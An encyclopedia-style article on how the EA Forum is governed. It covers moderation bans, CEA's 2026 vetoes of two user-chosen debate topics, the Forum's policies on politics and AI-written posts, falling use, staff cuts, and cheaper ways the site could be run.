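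The moderators have given much longer bans to people who created new accounts to get around a ban. They banned one user for ten years for doing this repeatedly, and banned Torres, the critic of effective altruism, until October 2042 because they had strong reason to believe Torres had done the same. One user thought these bans showed a bias against critics, and that an employee of a well-known EA organisation would have been punished less. Another replied that moderation would mean nothing if people could ignore it, though they thought ten years was silly and would have preferred an indefinite ban with a review. The user banned for ten years said that the extra accounts were a protest and had not benefited them personally.

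Users also disagreed about whether the moderators should name people who cheat. Some thought a public announcement could do far more harm than a month's ban, especially to someone who posts under their real name. Others answered that after FTX the community should be more willing to share true information about dishonest behaviour. The moderators removed one name from an old announcement and said they were rethinking the policy, but left other names up. One user, who thought publishing the names was useful, mainly wanted the moderators to treat everyone the same.

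## The vetoed debate topic of 2026 and CEA's control of the Forum

In early 2026, CEA vetoed the topic that Forum users had voted to discuss in their next debate week, a statement about threats to democracy. It then vetoed the runner-up as well, and only partly explained why. The Forum's moderators can ban people who cheat in its votes, but nobody had accused anyone of cheating in this one.

### How users chose a topic

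The Forum team owed users a debate week because the 2025 Donation Election fund had passed $15,000. On 13 January Tremlett asked for topic proposals and planned to put the ten most popular to a vote. He warned in a footnote that the Forum might be unable to host one of them for legal or "strong comms related" (public relations) reasons, though he thought this fairly unlikely.

The next day a user called Matrice Jacobine proposed the statement "Countering democratic backsliding is now a more urgent issue than more traditional longtermist concerns". Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks on a government, often by elected leaders. The traditional concerns are mostly risks of human extinction, such as from AI and engineered pandemics. The proposal got 36 karma, the same as Toby Ord's proposal on AI timelines and more than anything else in the thread.

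Voting opened on 27 January. In *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*, Tremlett (2026) posted ten statements as comments, and users upvoted those they wanted to debate. The statement with the most karma at 9am on 2 February would win.

| Statement (shortened) | Karma | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Countering democratic backsliding is more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns | 59 | Vetoed |
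| Policy or institutional approaches to AI safety are more effective than technical alignment work | 36 | Vetoed |
| If AI turns out well for humans, it will for other sentient beings too | 28 | Debated in March |
| EA focuses too much on AI | 23 | Not chosen |
| Six others | 17–21 | Not chosen |

Strong votes count for more and users could upvote several statements, so these totals are not head counts. They may also include a few votes that arrived too late to count. Even so, the democracy statement clearly led, with more than twice the karma of the one that users eventually debated.

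A footnote warned voters that CEA might veto a topic for "legal and practical reasons" and replace it with the second-placed one, though Tremlett thought this very unlikely. Under the democracy statement, he added that the Forum's policy on politics would require the discussion to "stay quite meta". The team might also disqualify the topic if it lacked the capacity to moderate it properly.

Before voting closed, one user tried to prevent the problem by suggesting a debate about practical ways to counter backsliding. Tremlett was open to this but asked how it would work as a full sentence.

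### Two vetoes

Tremlett announced a delay on 2 February in *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes* (Tremlett, 2023), a thread of short notes he has added to since 2023. He said he couldn't name a winner yet because the leading topic touched on the politics policy, and he apologised for not checking this before the vote. He wrote that it was now "very likely" that the Forum could not host the debate, and reminded users that Substack and Twitter had no such policy.

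Four users objected. Clara Torres Latorre thought the debate would be a good chance to answer the charge that effective altruists ignore systemic change. She argued that refusing even to try would be fair evidence that the movement lives in an ivory tower. Nick Laing doubted that effective altruists could do much about backsliding, but he wanted to hear ideas and said the team could always shut the debate down if it turned nasty. Ben Stevenson thought the rules already allowed the debate.

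The fourth was Aaron Gertler, who had led development of the politics policy. He wanted the team to make an exception, at least as a test. In his view, the government of the world's leading aid funder and AI power wanted to cut aid drastically and speed up AI while explicitly disregarding safety. He considered that a natural subject for effective altruists, even leaving aside the question of democracy.

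Tremlett found the comments useful and promised an update. Laing joked that he would accept it if the "forum dictators" banned a democratically selected topic about democratic backsliding.

On 2 March, Tremlett (2026) wrote in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* that "we have vetoed the first two topics" and that there was little he could sensibly share about "internal wranglings". He and Sarah Cheng, who still ran the Forum, thought it was important for the movement to have these conversations, and he hoped to run one of the two debates later in the year. The third-placed statement, which Tremlett had submitted himself, became the topic of the debate week on AGI and animals. There is no sign that his submission affected the vetoes.

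Andrew Roxby replied that vetoing the community's first choice without giving a reason could be "corrosive" to the Forum's norms and to people's trust in each other's good faith. He also pointed out that, under the politics policy, the Forum will not prohibit content because it is political. The team answered that it was frustrated too and that the decision was not arbitrary, but that saying more didn't make sense.

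These replies suggest that the decision came from somewhere in CEA outside the Forum team, though CEA has not said who made it. By late September, neither topic had appeared among the debates and discussion threads in Tremlett's list of posts.

### Do the rules on politics explain the vetoes?

The policy, *Politics on the EA Forum*, dates from an earlier US presidential campaign. It keeps posts for or against particular candidates, and posts about policies with "only tenuous connection" to the main EA causes, off the front page by putting them in the "Personal blog" category. Posts about policies directly connected to a core cause, such as a campaign to increase Canadian aid, can stay on the front page. The policy allows exceptions, for example if a "Destroy Human Civilization" party were leading the polls in a country with nuclear weapons. Laing and Gertler both thought the situation in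 2026 was getting closer to that.

A reader had complained in a comment that the policy does not list the main causes or define "too tenuous". The reader also worried that the policy could keep an important new cause from being noticed. Democracy is a good example, since it is hard for a subject to become a core cause if the Forum won't promote a debate about whether it should be one. The reader suggested a trial period with political posts on the front page, and Gertler later suggested something similar.

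The moderators had enforced the policy on the day of the 2024 US election. Rendall (2024) complained in *Politics and the EA Forum* that they had moved his post off the front page after it earned 23 karma in about an hour. The post compared the presidential candidates on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people abroad, and urged Americans to vote accordingly. Anyone with the link could still read it, but it began to get less attention.

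A commenter called lilly saw a double standard, because the moderators had left the posts about Nonlinear on the front page even though they led to heated arguments and affected far fewer people. Neel Nanda agreed that this was inconsistent but wanted less of both. James Herbert asked for examples of political discussions that had harmed the Forum. Someone replied that these discussions had mostly been civil, but perhaps only because the policy kept them rare. That explanation is plausible but hard to test without relaxing the policy.

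The policy clearly covers Rendall's post, which endorsed a candidate. The democracy statement is a less obvious case, because it mentioned no politician and was about comparing causes, which is what debate weeks are for. Still, anyone arguing that backsliding is urgent would probably have had to discuss the US government, and the moderators would have had to police those arguments for a week.

The policy does not explain the second veto. The vetoed topic was whether policy work does more for AI safety than technical research. AI safety is one of the movement's largest causes, so a post on that question would belong on the front page under the written rules. CEA gave no separate reason for this veto. It might have worried about how a public debate about influencing governments would look, but nobody has said so.

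### What charity law allows

CEA may have had legal concerns, since both footnotes mentioned them. Charity law limits political activity in both the US and the UK. A US charity with 501(c)(3) status, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income, may not support or oppose candidates for public office. It can lobby on legislation, as long as this isn't a substantial part of its work. Charities in England and Wales can campaign for policy changes that would further their purposes, but they may not support a political party or candidate.

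Neither set of rules stops a charity from hosting a discussion about whether democracy is in danger. The risk is that the discussion might turn into advice about whom to vote for, and 2026 was a midterm election year in the US. A charity also takes less risk if it applies the same rules to every user's post than if it chooses some political posts to promote. Jason, a regular commenter on the Forum, made a similar point about Rendall's post in 2024. He thought there might be legal implications if moderators put explicitly partisan posts about some candidates on the front page but not posts about others.

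A debate week, with its front-page banner and invited posts, is about the most promotion the Forum can give a subject. A cautious lawyer might therefore object to a debate week about backsliding but not to a user's post on the same subject. Legal caution is a weaker explanation for the veto of the AI topic, because that topic involved no candidate, party or particular law.

Jason also had a practical reason for caution. He expected most partisan posts about US politics to favour the same side, and thought effective altruists would have to work with whoever won. That concern applies to the democracy topic even if the topic was legal. CEA could have given either reason publicly without revealing much about its internal discussions.

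### CEA's powers over the Forum

CEA owns the site, employs the team that runs it, pays for its moderation and decides what it is for. Cheng had wanted the team to focus on getting a steady supply of good posts from a small group of strong contributors. That didn't fit CEA's goals at the time, so in 2025 the team worked mostly on growth and spent less time on the Forum. In a 2024 discussion of CEA's strategy, a member of the team said that they valued users' feedback but would not always do what users would vote for, because their aim was to improve the world and satisfying the community was only one way to do that.

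Since Cheng left in 2026, one employee, Tremlett, has had much of the day-to-day control. He describes himself as responsible for the Forum's success. He leads the moderation team, runs the debate weeks, writes the movement's newsletter and chooses posts for the weekly digest. During the trial of the featured page in July and August, he also chose its posts, except those that qualified by karma.

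The written rules are in Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which other members of the team have since revised. The guide asks people to be kind, stay on topic and be honest. Moderators may remove harassment, deliberate misinformation, spam, advocacy of serious harm and posts that reveal an anonymous user's name. The guide says moderators try to intervene lightly but reserve the right to do whatever they think is correct. Another internal document, *Some moderation team principles*, lets a moderator issue a warning alone but requires them to consult the others before banning anyone.

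Users can appeal a decision through an online form. In August 2025 the guide said the team was still working on a process to have someone outside the moderation team review every appeal. Some CEA staff could also see the appeals, including any complaints about CEA.

### When the moderators have a conflict of interest

In July 2025 the moderators adopted a policy for cases involving someone they have a personal connection to. Cheng (2025) published it that October as *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*. Under the policy, moderators should tell their colleagues about any connection. The closer the connection, the stronger the reason for someone else to take charge, although the moderator with the connection may still offer an opinion. A moderator whose partner or employer is involved should try hard to avoid even appearing to influence the result.

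The rule about employers, if applied strictly, would exclude CEA's staff from any case about CEA. The policy makes CEA a "special case" because so many moderators work there and CEA pays for moderation. CEA employees should preferably let an outside moderator handle the case, and the whole team should "generally err against moderating criticisms of CEA". At least two of the five moderators at the time, Cheng and Tremlett, worked for CEA.

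Suppose a user posts an angry accusation that CEA wastes money, including one sentence rude enough to break the rules. Under the policy, a moderator from outside CEA should decide what to do, and should probably be more lenient than if the post were about another charity. But Cheng, then the head moderator, acknowledged that she could always influence decisions, for example by vetoing them. She planned to defer to the outside moderators in cases about CEA. Readers had to trust her to do so, because by default the team doesn't announce when a moderator has stepped aside.

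The policy is unusually frank, and its bias in favour of critics is sensible. But it covers only moderation. It doesn't specify who should decide whether to feature a criticism of CEA, or whether CEA should be able to veto a debate because of its own interests. The 2026 vetoes therefore fell outside the only written safeguard against this kind of conflict of interest.

### The rules on AI-written posts

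In May 2026 the team addressed a different problem in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026). Moderators were seeing a lot of posts that looked substantial but contained few or no ideas. The team did not want to ban AI-written text, because some authors find it helpful and some readers don't mind it. It also did not trust votes alone to filter out these posts, since readers can waste a lot of time before realising a post is empty.

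The first version required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. The commenter Austin called this "awful", because the opening line should interest the reader or convey the main point. Another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought it implied that such posts were somehow bad. Tremlett confirmed that he had partly meant to slightly discourage using AI for final drafts.

The rule did not work well. Some people who had used AI only for research disclosed it unnecessarily, while others posted text that was nearly all AI-written and claimed to have edited it heavily. On 3 July the team dropped the requirement and began scanning posts with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Each post now gets either no label or one of three, ranging from "Partly AI-written" to almost entirely AI-written. The team set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label.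 It doesn't label comments or quick takes, and authors can dispute a label with the moderators.

Users disagreed about what a label should indicate. Brad West pointed out that someone could take faulty reasoning from an AI and rewrite it in their own words, while another author might check an AI's draft carefully over several rounds. The first author would get the more favourable label. Laing replied that the quality of the ideas was only half of what he cared about; he also wanted to know he was talking to a person. The labels serve Laing's purpose well but are a poor guide to whether a post is worth reading.

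Moderators judge quality separately. Over the previous year they had been moving more posts they considered off-topic or poor to "Personal blog", and AI-written posts were especially likely to be moved. This gives moderators more discretion than the labels do, since judging quality is much more subjective than running a post through a detector. But the change in July shows that the team will revise a rule when it doesn't work, and Tremlett credited two critics with influencing the new version.

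### How independent the Forum is

CEA can remove a post, make it harder to find, or decide which subjects the Forum promotes. Users have accused it of abusing all three powers, but the evidence is much stronger for some accusations than for others.

| What CEA can do | What readers can still do | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a post | Read it only if the author publishes it elsewhere | No known case of removal for criticising CEA |
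| Make a post less visible | Find it with a link or by changing their settings | Rendall's election post; the Community section |
| Choose what to promote | Write about the subject themselves | The two vetoes; the featured page |

CEA appears to tolerate a lot of harsh criticism on the Forum, including long posts about its handling of FTX and of the Community section. The top comment on one CEA fundraising post attacked the Forum team's spending and direction. It had more karma than the post, and 23 readers agreed with it while 2 disagreed. Another user accused CEA of hiding its finances for the sake of appearances.

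Removed posts are hard to count, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove there are none. But the guide says moderators will notify authors of removals, and an author could easily publish the post on LessWrong or Substack and complain. A pattern of removing criticism of CEA would probably be public knowledge by now.

The subject of the first veto was not banned either. *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, a post about silence on authoritarianism at EA conferences, stayed up. Its author described mentioning the subject at an EA Global conference and then meeting a first-time attendee who had wondered why nobody else was talking about it. A reading list for an event called *Should democracy be an EA focus area* includes that post and several others on democracy.

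Reduced visibility is a more serious concern, because few readers change their settings to see hidden posts. But the categories also affect posts that CEA would presumably like people to see. When the team launched *The featured page*, Laing listed five posts he admired and asked whether they would qualify. Tremlett said three would. He would probably leave out a motivational post by Julia Wise, though he loved it, and would include the fifth only because it had over 100 karma. He also expected to exclude most criticism of CEA, and asked users to tell him if he was wrong about this.

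In August he decided to keep the page. Abraham Rowe told him that the page had made it harder to see where conversation was happening, and that he had missed a relevant post and was using the Forum less. Tremlett replied that the old front page was still available and that the post Rowe missed had been on the featured page. Still, Rowe's experience suggests a risk in relying on one person's selection, since readers who can't find a discussion may stop looking for it.

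The vetoes are the strongest evidence that CEA limits the Forum's independence. CEA asked users what they wanted to debate, rejected their first two choices and kept most of its reasons private. It had reserved the right to do this, and a charity may have legal advice that it can't publish. But without the reasons, users can't tell whether it was protecting the charity, its reputation or its relations with a government or donor. They also can't tell which subjects it would reject next time.

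Complaints about CEA's openness had been common long before this. When critics raised the Forum's spending in the comments on the fundraising post, CEA promised to discuss it in a later post, but ten months later it had not done so. A member of the Forum team admitted that things were sometimes overlooked and that CEA was not as open as it should be. The team member could spend hours on a public reply but had no way to value that time when estimating the team's impact, so the time was valued at zero.

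In June 2026 Tremlett reminded users that anyone can start a debate on the Forum. A user could presumably post either of the vetoed statements as a poll, although a poll about democracy would have to follow the politics policy. A user's poll would also not have the banner or the invited authors to help attract readers.

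## Falling use, staff cuts and other ways of running the Forum

CEA has kept control of the Forum but assigned fewer people to it. It made most of these cuts after the number of users had fallen for two years.

Monthly users peaked at 5,509 in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. Will Aldred pointed out in a comment on Cheng's January 2025 post that the number had fallen 35% two years later, to 3,561. The scandal presumably attracted some readers who were never going to stay, and use was still higher than in early 2022. Cheng accepted that the fall might be a correction, but worried because it had continued throughout 2024.

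Use had levelled off that October. Li (2026) reports in *CEA is growing again* that 11,318 people logged in at least once in 2024 and 11,419 in 2025. The number who read at least 20 posts and also wrote something hardly changed, going from 1,809 to 1,798. Cheng later listed stopping the decline among the team's achievements. But she had taken charge only in late August 2024, so use levelled off very soon after her new approach began, and some of the change may have been luck.

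### Why use fell

Applications to CEA's EA Global conferences fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024, from 5,988 to 3,460. A dull front page is unlikely to put many people off applying to a conference, so Aldred took this as evidence that the main causes of the Forum's decline lay outside the site. Jason suggested two such causes. People had more reason to write up ambitious projects when money was plentiful, because someone might fund them, and critics had more hope of getting reforms just after FTX collapsed.

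Cheng had believed something similar for most of her time on the team, but a colleague changed her mind. As far as she knew, traffic to 80,000 Hours was still growing, and its website links to Forum posts. She concluded that the Forum lacked good content, not visitors. She also thought blaming outside causes would be the "easy way out" for someone in her job. She believed CEA had deliberately spent less on events when funding became scarce, which could have reduced conference applications.

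Ryan Carey had a better explanation for the difference. 80,000 Hours reaches many people who have no connection to effective altruism, whereas the Forum mostly serves people already in the movement. If the movement shrank or lost enthusiasm, this would affect the Forum long before it affected 80,000 Hours.

Outside causes probably explain most of the fall in Forum use, but they don't explain why it barely recovered in 2025. Attendance at EA Global rose by 28% that year, and 18% more people clicked on a link in the EA Newsletter, but Forum log-ins rose by only 1%. If Forum use simply followed the movement, it should have recovered too. The comparison is not a clean test, because CEA was marketing its conferences harder while taking staff off the Forum.

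Some users gave reasons for posting less. The user geoffrey disliked "drive-by" posts, where organisations answered comments only while the post was on the front page, and now used Slack, Discord or Twitter for conversation and the Forum more as an archive. Jonas Hallgren felt more comfortable on LessWrong because he saw less moral outrage there. He mentioned recent arguments about the "meat-eater problem", the worry that people saved by charities will go on to eat farmed animals.

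Ebenezer Dukakis thought the way to earn karma was to write "10 pages defending a thesis that is obvious" instead of half a page on a revolutionary one. As evidence, he compared his own suggestion to sue OpenAI, which got 4 karma, with a later one that got 173. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that Dukakis's suggestion was a reply to a comment on someone else's quick take, while the later one was its own quick take, which far more people would see.

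Some former users had simply forgotten the Forum existed, and said the team should email them more often. Until early 2025, the site did not email people by default when someone mentioned them by name.

### Staff and money

The Forum's budget is hard to separate from that of CEA's Online Team, which also produces the newsletter and builds websites for other projects. In the first half of 2023 the team had eight people and a budget of up to $2 million a year. Cheng later put the budget at close to $1.6 million for six people, including about $960,000 for staff. By 2025 it was about $1.3 million.

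| When | Work on the Forum (FTE) | Budget of the whole Online Team |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | Up to $2 million |
| Before the cuts | About 5 | – |
| January 2025 | 3.5 | – |
| June 2025 | 2.5 | $1.3 million |
| Late 2025 | About 2 | – |
| 2026 | Just over 1.5 | – |

Cheng gave the figure of 5 when describing what the team achieved in 2025, but in January of that year she had already estimated it at 3.5, so the higher figure probably dates from 2024.

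Cheng's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* breaks down the Forum's 2.5 FTE as one of engineering, three-quarters of content work, half of management and a quarter of design. She put the cost at about $600,000 a year plus some overheads, which is less than 3% of CEA's spending in 2025. CEA as a whole was growing. It says its core staff rose from 42 to 66 that year.

Even before these cuts, Cheng had grown doubtful about spending on software. The team had made pages load faster and adjusted how quickly the front page changed for frequent and occasional visitors, but neither had much effect on use. With less engineering time, bugs took longer to fix and users waited longer for help. In June 2025 nobody was officially responsible for approving new accounts at weekends, so a newcomer could wait several days.

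### Is the Forum worth $6 an hour?

A commenter on the June update calculated that each hour people spent on the Forum cost about $6.17. The Forum had 2.5 of the team's 6 full-time-equivalent staff, so its share of the $1.3 million was about $1,480 a day, and people spent about 240 hours a day on the site. The commenter suspected that people would use the Forum much less if they had to pay that much, and concluded that CEA should spend less time running it.

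For comparison, the same commenter looked at one round of an introductory online course in 2023. Each hour of staff time led to 1.58 attendances, each involving three hours of preparation and one of discussion. With staff time at $30 an hour, an hour of engagement cost $4.75, which the commenter considered roughly similar given the uncertainty.

Another user, Will, objected that what readers would pay is the wrong measure, because they have ordinary incomes and are used to free websites, and much of the benefit goes to the people they help. Will valued his own work over four years at $1 million or more, guessed that the Forum had added 20% to it, and had spent about 500 hours reading there. That comes to $400 an hour, about 65 times the cost. The result depends almost entirely on his guesses. If the Forum had added 0.3% to his work, the benefit would be $6 an hour, slightly less than the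 cost.

The first commenter replied that people who want to do good should already take this into account. If someone thinks another hour on the Forum would do less good than giving $6.17 to the best charity they know, they shouldn't want CEA to spend $6.17 on providing that hour. This argument is reasonable if readers can predict what an hour will be worth, but much of the value may come from a few posts that nobody expected to matter.

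The larger problem is that $6.17 is an average, while CEA has to decide whether to have one more or one fewer employee. At the 2025 budget, one full-time post costs about $217,000 a year. If CEA cut one post and people then spent 10% less time on the site, it would save about $25 for each hour lost. If they spent half as much time there, it would save about $5 for each hour lost.

In 2025, staffing fell from 3.5 FTE to about 2 and use barely changed, which supports the commenter's view. But people can keep visiting a forum out of habit for a while, and losing ten of its best writers would hardly affect the number of log-ins.

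Hours are also a poor measure of value. An hour spent arguing about a scandal counts as much as an hour that persuades someone to move a large donation, while time spent drafting a post in another program may not count at all. If staffing were 1.5 FTE and use stayed the same, the cost would fall to about $3.70 an hour, and the Forum would look like better value even if the posts got worse. Vasco Grilo had argued in January that the team should focus more explicitly on donations and career choices, which are closer to CEA's goals but much harder to trace to a website.

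### More users or better writers

When Cheng took over, the team measured success by monthly users, clicks and time on the site. In January 2025 she proposed that the team's members see themselves as community builders who would recruit strong writers and steer discussion more actively. She guessed that the equivalent of 3.5 full-time staff was already too few, partly because one person working on content could not keep up with every subject effective altruists care about.

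By June, the team had shifted towards other projects because of CEA's strategy, which was to increase the number of people who engage with its programmes by 7.5% to 10%. The number grew by 20% to 25%. Cheng still believed in her January plan and warned that cutting the Forum's resources risked losing most of its value.

When Cheng left in July 2026, she was proud of meeting the team's growth targets but had mixed feelings about them. She thought her own work had come uncomfortably close to "goodharting", which means improving a measure at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. CEA counted anyone who logged in to the Forum during the year as exploring effective altruism, so someone who came to argue would count as much as someone who came to learn about malaria. Drama also drew the most engagement, even though the comments on it were poor, so a team rewarded for engagement would have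 little reason to discourage it.

CEA tries to guard against this. One of its internal principles is "Greater than Numbers", and Li gives the example of a job and opportunities board that CEA held off advertising because it wasn't ready. CEA also has good reasons to want growth, since more people may mean more donations and more careers spent on important problems. But Cheng thought the Forum was a bad place to pursue it. She wanted to copy a LessWrong feature that lets moderators reject weak contributions, even though fewer people would post at first. She preferred a small, healthy community to a big one like the rest of the internet.

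Users who replied to *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* (Tremlett and Cheng, 2026) wanted different things from the site. Titotal asked for more outside experts, including people who disagree with the movement's basic ideas. Another user had enjoyed how warm the site felt during the giving season and suggested a monthly question that anyone could answer. A third wanted lists of good posts chosen by people with a track record, and a fourth complained of "authority bias" and of writing posts that got no reaction.

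Clara Torres Latorre asked for more unserious posts to make newcomers feel welcome. She withdrew the request after seeing how much AI-generated text people were posting, particularly "independent researchers" who claimed to have solved alignment. She still thought posting was scarier than it should be for many people with something to say.

### MacAskill's verdict

MacAskill called the Forum underwhelming in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, mainly because of the quality of discussion. He thought LessWrong was a much better choice for someone who wants a thoughtful response to a blog post. His impression was that most public discussion of EA revolved around a few writers, such as the bloggers Bentham's Bulldog and Richard Chappell, partly because so few others were taking part. Plenty of good analysis still happened, but mostly in person, in private Slack channels or in shared documents.

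He thought a forum could settle into being either lively or dull, because good writers keep a discussion lively but stay away from a dull one. LessWrong had declined in this way before its relaunch. Cheng had made a similar argument for concentrating on a small group of contributors.

Nick Laing agreed that the Forum could be more vibrant, but did not think this was the only measure of the movement's health, or perhaps even the most important. Another commenter replied that intellectual excitement had attracted so many talented people to EA in the first place.

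MacAskill gave little evidence for his comparison with LessWrong, although Hallgren's preference for posting there is consistent with it. Comparing the comments on essays posted to both sites would be a better test. The Forum has also shown signs of improvement since. In July 2026 Ben West, CEA's former interim managing director, wrote that he was "pretty pleased" with that year's output. He said the event on Anthony DiGiovanni's argument about cluelessness had made him think about his own work more than perhaps any other online event that year.

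### Three cheaper ways to run it

At a retreat in spring 2025, the Online Team discussed whether the Forum was worth the salaries spent on it. Cheng's *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* (2025) describes the options the team discussed. She presented it as an exercise, and it did not change CEA's plans for the site.

The mildest option was to stop all new engineering and only fix what broke. Cheng thought this was plausible but probably a mistake, because writers might leave for Substack if the Forum fell too far behind. It would also have ruled out her plan to let moderators reject posts, which needed an engineer.

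Another option was to let the Forum become a bulletin board. Organisations would post their news, and the team would stop running events, recruiting authors and sorting posts. Cheng expected a downward spiral in which announcements would discourage discussion, good writers would leave, and the site would feel even more like a job board. She thought people might no longer be able to use it to propose ideas, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development, or to hold organisations to account.

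Several commenters doubted that this would happen so easily. One expected people to keep posting research even if CEA stopped managing the content. Jason wondered whether the team could limit the number of announcements on the front page, which would take little staff time. He also asked how much content work the team had done in the past. Cheng thought this work had always taken a bit less than one full-time position, but said far more organisations had learned about the Forum since 2022.

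The cheapest option was to close the site and move everyone to the movement's existing subreddit, where CEA wouldn't have to pay for servers or engineers. CEA would lose the separate vote for agreement, the custom events and control over the site's future. Reddit also makes it very easy to vote twice with different accounts. Cheng said she goes to Reddit for "the memes and drama" and rarely reads serious posts there. Moving would save about three salaries but probably lose many users.

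Lizka Vaintrob, who had left the team, thought that either the bulletin board or Reddit would be a serious mistake. She warned that some changes that looked temporary would be hard to reverse. For example, if CEA "paused" the Forum to think about its future, she thought people would probably not come back.

### Volunteers, donors and new owners

One commenter suggested that the movement's many programmers could maintain the site for free. Cheng replied that anyone could already work on the code and outsiders occasionally did, but that it was hard to learn and the team had little time to help. She had volunteered on a few coding projects herself and had usually lost interest quickly. Another commenter with experience of open-source software said that useful long-term volunteers are extremely hard to find unless the program is very popular or interesting. CEA thought it more realistic to use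 volunteers to welcome newcomers and sort posts, and it advertised for them that June.

Users also proposed using a paid forum provider, or having someone moderate the subreddit for a few months to see whether it improved. Manuel Allgaier had told Cheng in January that he was glad effective altruists had their own site, because Reddit and Twitter promote whatever keeps people scrolling. Another suggestion was to combine the Forum with event sign-ups, job applications and private chat in a kind of intranet for the movement. Cheng said some people at CEA were interested in moving that way, but she wanted to repair the community before adding more software.

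A crowdfunding campaign might have raised money and shown how much users value the site. Cheng was interested in trying one.

Vaintrob raised the question of who should own the Forum. She described CEA as the custodian of something many other people had built, and argued that if its team could not commit to looking after the site, it should start handing the site over responsibly. Even if the team stopped working altogether, nobody else could take over without CEA's agreement, so users couldn't wait for a competitor to do better.

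Cheng answered that nobody at CEA wanted to close the Forum or cut its moderation. But she didn't promise to run it for five years, the kind of commitment Oliver Habryka had made when he revived LessWrong, and she wondered whether that made her unsuited to the job. Another commenter thought she was being too hard on herself, and said that CEA could make the promise as an organisation, just as it could replace its chief executive. The commenter added that users would want plenty of warning if the Forum was likely to close.

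### Since July 2026

Cheng left for 80,000 Hours, and Rory Fenton temporarily took over the Online Team. Tremlett became the Forum's product lead. In a comment on Cheng's farewell post, he wrote that he was more hopeful about the site than he had been for a long time, because of the support she had won for it within CEA and the strategy they had developed together. The Forum now depends heavily on him, and he expected to be away, probably for all of September.

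The featured page, his first major change, is partly a response to having so few staff. He explained in *The featured page* that growth and AI-generated text are both likely to bring more weak posts, and that picking out the best takes less work than removing everything else. He also wanted to keep senior people who make decisions about money and jobs but have little time to search the site. He expected moderators to choose about six posts a week and readers' votes to add another two.

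Several readers disliked the large pictures, so Tremlett used Claude to code a plainer list, which was soon on the site. A team with little engineering time can evidently still make small changes quickly.

Tremlett promised in July to explain the Forum's new direction "fairly soon". Cheng had described it as putting ideas first, whereas CEA measures its success in attracting talent by people's careers. She also expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to support research into how to do the most good. CEA would try to make sure that the movement kept doing this research, and perhaps got better at it, but would not do the research itself.

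Tremlett, posting as tobytrem, thought he had time for two themed weeks beyond those already planned for the 2026 giving season, and asked users what they wanted. One user worried that so many new organisations had joined the Forum that their appeals would push each other off the front page.
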